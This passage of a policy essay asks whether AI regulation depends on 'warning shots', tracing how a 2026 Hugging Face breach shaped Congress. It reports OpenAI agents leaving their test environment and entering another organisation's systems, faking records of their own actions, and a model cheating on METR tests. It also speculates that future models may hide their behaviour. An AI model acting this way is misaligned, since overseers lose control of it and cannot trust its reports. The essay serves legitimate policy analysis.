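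In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were soon negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, and people with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that the resignation was its main motivation. Birkland would not count a resignation as a focusing event, because the person resigning chooses when to do it. Yet this one apparently influenced the three senators more than the breach had, though the anonymous sources may have had their own reasons for saying so. What happened in July may also have made people pay more attention to Coxon.

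The companies' position changed at about the same time. In September Amodei called for the industry to control the pace of development, and Altman agreed. OpenAI told Congress that it wanted common standards even if they slowed progress in its models' capabilities. Politicians find it much easier to regulate an industry that says it needs regulation. The breach probably contributed to this change, which would make it an indirect cause of some later proposals. But AI companies also had commercial reasons to prefer one national law to many state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the technology industry's failure so far to get such a law. In July 2025, a year before the breach, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The willingness to let states regulate that is so clear in the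 December proposals therefore existed before the breach.

A comparison like the one Luca and colleagues made for gun laws is not possible here, because the whole country experienced the same breach at the same time. The best available evidence is the order of events and what the participants said. It suggests that the breach had a large effect on attention, some effect on the number and strength of bills, and hardly any on the law so far.

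It is still early, however. Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, even though the proposal was old. The same interval after the Hugging Face breach would end in December 2027, and the two-year period Birkland used in his early work would end in July 2028.

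## Whether to rely on an AI disaster to prompt action

The Hugging Face breach has led to little law, which raises the question of whether governments will regulate AI only after something worse. People who work on AI safety use the term "warning shot" for a limited AI disaster or near miss that might prompt action before a larger one. On 15 September 2026 ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to move quickly on AI safety bills, writing that Congress "may not receive another warning shot". FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that the House was about to start a recess lasting until after the midterm elections, and that it left a day early.

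People disagree about how much an AI disaster would help prompt action, and so about how far to plan around one, though nobody in this dispute says they want one.

### Planning for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the London research institute Chatham House, makes the fullest case for planning around a crisis. It starts from the premise that countries can't currently agree on binding rules for AI, and argues that a crisis can briefly remove the political obstacles. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in 1986, for example, governments agreed to safety conventions that the Cold War had blocked. But governments in a crisis mostly use institutions that already exist, so they need to build the ones they'll want beforehand.

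The paper compares the responses to three crises. The 2008 financial crisis led to stricter capital rules and closer monitoring of banks around the world. COVID-19 killed millions of people but led to few lasting international arrangements. WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in a day in 2017, disrupted British hospitals. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but hardly any international rules followed. Chatham House uses these cases to derive four conditions that make durable rules more likely. The last column of the table below applies them to the Hugging Face breach, which happened after the paper came out.

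| Condition | Financial crisis, 2008 | COVID-19 | Hugging Face breach, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what went wrong | Mostly | No, the origin of the virus is still in dispute | They agree on the main facts but not on what to conclude |
| The harm affects all major powers alike | Yes, according to Chatham House | It reached all of them, but they competed for vaccines and blamed one another | No, it fell mainly on one company |
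| Governments trust the experts | Yes, central bankers and regulators | Often not | Partly, though OpenAI asked the outside investigators to cover only one week |
| Institutions already exist | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 | The World Health Organization, which can't enforce its rules | Public testing institutes, which depend on companies' cooperation |

On this account, nobody should have expected the breach to produce a treaty. But the evidence for the conditions is thin, since only one of the three crises met them all. The harm in 2008 was also spread less evenly than the paper claims. No Canadian bank failed and China's banks were largely unaffected, yet both countries adopted the new rules. Existing institutions may therefore matter more than evenly shared harm.

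The blogger gabsherm makes a similar argument about Congress in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, claiming that the content of crisis legislation comes almost entirely from existing proposals. In 2022, for instance, about 15 months after the discovery of the SolarWinds hack of government networks, Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. The law drew heavily on the work of an official commission, which had published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the hack was discovered.

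The 2008 bank rescue, another of gabsherm's examples, is a less clear case. Treasury officials had prepared a plan months earlier, and Congress passed a law within two weeks of receiving a three-page draft. But the House voted down the first version, and the Treasury then used most of the early money to buy shares in banks, although it had asked for the power to buy bad mortgage assets. Gabsherm also concedes that in all the essay's examples the successful proposals came through relationships inside government. The examples are therefore a weak precedent for outside campaigners.

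### Why a warning might not work

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that no event would make everyone agree it was time to prepare for AI with general, human-like abilities. He described a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, but in five of the eight groups of three, nobody did. Yudkowsky thought people in such groups were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expected no similar signal that would let people prepare for AI without embarrassment.

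He was addressing people who wanted to put off research on AI safety, so his argument applies less directly to legislators. Later events have also partly undercut his argument. The heads of leading AI companies signed the extinction statement in 2023, and in September 2026 some of them called for slower development. An official could then repeat the worry without looking foolish. But two days after the September call, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax".

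Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, expects most people to misread an AI disaster. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), she imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. The news comes out one hospital at a time, with a different explanation for each, such as a power cut or a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on. She thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. If so, campaigners have to persuade people beforehand, just as they would if they expected no disaster.

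Birkland's work on school shootings supports her, since rival groups used the explanations they already held to account for the same murders. The cause of the breach, by contrast, was public within five days of Hugging Face's announcement, but only because OpenAI identified its own agents and said so, which a criminal would not have done. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in the same month, and *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) notes that nobody had confirmed whether AI played a part. Misattribution is therefore a bigger danger with deliberate misuse than with an accident at a large company willing to admit it.

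Leicht adds in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that some of AI's largest effects may never produce a focusing event. For example, employers might hire slightly fewer people each year, with no month bad enough to make headlines. DeLeo's studies of disease suggest that officials usually ignore problems that grow slowly. However, the data centre electricity rule that Trump signed in December addressed a gradual problem that people could see on their bills.

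Governments also responded to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos before any disaster. In *AI risks are here*, Bracy (2026) reports that the model's ability to find thousands of weaknesses in important software got governments' attention, and that Trump soon signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI. A convincing demonstration can apparently prompt some of the action that people expect a disaster to prompt, though the order relied on voluntary testing.

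Two of Leicht's other claims look too strong after 2026. He wrote that near misses have very little political effect, but the breach injured nobody and still led to bills and a Senate hearing. He also thought the first wake-up call would matter far more than later ones, because politicians would have taken sides by the time the later ones came. Yet Congress's proposals in December were stronger than those in July. Kingdon's view that a second accident makes people see a trend instead of a fluke fits these months better. Leicht may still be right in the longer run, since people get used to events that become common.

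A disaster can also increase enthusiasm for AI. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists public hostility to further development among its eight conditions for a successful warning, and argues that the most discussed disasters are unlikely to meet that condition. If someone used AI to design a virus, governments might spend more on AI to design vaccines. If an AI weapon won a battle, other armies would want similar weapons. After the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive similarly concluded that defenders needed broad access to AI. The essay sets a high standard because it favours halting work on more capable general AI. An event could fall short of that standard and still lead to a useful law on incident reporting.

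The first serious disaster might also come too late to help. Early arguments about AI safety often assumed that AI would seem harmless until people could no longer control it. *Preparing for a warning shot* suggests that this assumption now looks weaker, and the incidents of 2026 support that view, since models misbehaved visibly while people could still stop them. But future models may be better at hiding what they do. Even a disaster that most people survive could leave governments too busy responding to prevent the next one. None of Congress's early COVID laws, for example, was meant to prevent another pandemic.

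### Acting without a tested remedy

*The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath and Wenzelburger, 2026) points out that governments sometimes act without a worked-out proposal. In ordinary politics officials have plenty of information and disagree about what it means, but when a danger is new, they may have so little that specialists can't tell whether any remedy would work. If the public is alarmed, officials then reach for an "ad hoc solution", such as a measure from another field or the precautionary principle, which in its strict form means restricting something until there is good evidence that it is safe. Because officials can't judge whether the measure will work, they choose it mainly because it fits their values and they expect the public to support it.

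One of Hemesath and Wenzelburger's examples is the European Union's moratorium on new genetically modified crops, which lasted from 1998 to 2004. A World Trade Organization panel later ruled that the delay had broken trade rules, and European farmers still grow hardly any of these crops. Precaution makes sense when a mistake would be irreversible, but people organise around a temporary measure, which can then outlast the uncertainty that justified it. Hemesath and Wenzelburger present their account as hypotheses that still need testing.

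AI policy in 2026 fits only half of this description. Nobody has much evidence about which rules would work, but Congress has plenty of proposals, and some of them have little to do with the event that drew attention to them. According to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*, the bills that the ten House members wanted to speed up included one on disclosing training data, one on AI's environmental impact, and the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to computing power. These may all be good ideas, but none would have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment.

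Other people worry that a crisis will produce too much regulation. The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments gain powers in emergencies and later give back only some of them. Chatham House itself acknowledges that crises have often led to new rules but not reliably to good ones. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut seven reactors within days and then decided to close the rest by 2022. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal power replaced much of the lost electricity and that the phase-out cost several billion euros a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. An earlier government had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and Chancellor Angela Merkel had postponed the phase-out only months before the accident. A policy can therefore be a costly mistake even if it was prepared before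 the crisis.

Congress has passed no safety rules for advanced AI, so excessive regulation has not been the problem in Washington so far. It could become one within weeks if an AI system killed a large number of people. Legislators can limit the harm by giving emergency powers an expiry date, but this only makes them reconsider those powers later. Congress set 16 parts of the Patriot Act to expire and in 2006 made 14 of them permanent.

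### What can be ready in advance

Chatham House's best example of a treaty drafted in advance is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases that warm the climate. Chatham House notes that the American-led draft was ready years before countries were willing to agree. No disaster prompted the agreement. Its supporters kept negotiating until the parties to the Montreal Protocol reached a consensus. The case is good evidence for writing proposals early, and it also suggests that advocates shouldn't wait for a crisis to present them.

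Trusted investigators would help with the problem of misattribution. METR and Redwood's account of the breach was soon used as evidence in Congress. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that the agents had successfully faked records of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the two groups evaluated. Investigators therefore need the legal power to demand a company's other records as well. They also need protection from politicians. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major hacks for the US government, existed only by executive order, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 during an inquiry. Congress passed a law to create the board that investigates air crashes, which makes that board much harder to abolish.

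Chatham House also recommends thresholds that would automatically give governments certain powers, such as demanding data from a company or restricting its operations. Since the financial crisis, bank regulators have similarly required banks to hold more capital if they score above a set level on measures of their importance to the financial system. Schwab, Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that thresholds could identify the incidents that need several countries to work together.

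A threshold is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. If governments had agreed to act when a model's time horizon passed 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol triggered action would have depended on how METR treated its cheating. The model's time horizon was 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and 71 hours if METR left it out. Governments can also decline to enforce a limit they have agreed to, as European finance ministers did in 2003 when they suspended the penalty procedure against France and Germany, which had both broken the 3 per cent deficit limit. An observable event, such as an AI system entering another organisation's computers without permission, would probably be a better trigger than a test score. It would also be easier to agree on if the automatic consequence were modest, because a false alarm would cost little if it led to an independent investigation but could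 cost a great deal if it led to a shutdown.

The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which began work on 19 November, is the main new standing body in Congress. Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) says that after a serious incident the caucus will bring together developers, experts and officials to brief members and identify possible responses. It will also endorse bills and let members outside the relevant committees take part. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) counts seven Republicans among its 26 founding members. Including the three co-chairs, the caucus contains eight of the nine House sponsors of the safety proposals introduced or drafted since the breach, so the first people to hear about the next incident will include members with bills to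 offer.

But a caucus can't subpoena a witness or send a bill to the floor. Sam Altman turned down a Senate subcommittee in September, and he could turn down the caucus too. The caucus's briefings could still help if members use them to check whether a bill would have prevented the incident they are being briefed on.

### When warnings turn out wrong

Hemesath and Wenzelburger's account suggests why problem brokers are tempted to exaggerate. When evidence is scarce, brokers rely heavily on emotional and moral appeals, and a good reputation can partly make up for missing data. Policy entrepreneurs who attach their proposals to a broker then depend on that broker's credibility, so they also lose support if the broker's forecast proves wrong. Leicht thought this had already happened to safety groups after their warnings about biological weapons.

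The best measurements of this harm come from other kinds of warning. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that more people died in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in that share increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. The comparison with AI is loose, because people can learn a weather office's record from many warnings. Nobody has such a record for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, so a few dramatic failed forecasts may influence people more than they should.

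Forecasters who say only that something *could* happen can still lose credibility if it doesn't. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike* reports that industry insiders warned in September 2026 that AI could end human life within the decade. Even if AI kills nobody, that warning may have been reasonable, since an event with a one in ten chance usually doesn't happen. But many listeners will remember it as a prediction. Brokers can reduce this risk by giving a probability and naming smaller things they expect sooner, such as more break-ins by AI agents, so that people can check their record before the decade is over.

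Caution also carries risks. One reader of Elmore's post suggested protecting credibility by saving some arguments for a moment when they would sound less extreme, and Elmore agreed. But if her account of warning shots is right, the public needs to have heard an explanation before the event. A broker who saves the main argument for the crisis may find that people have already settled on another one.
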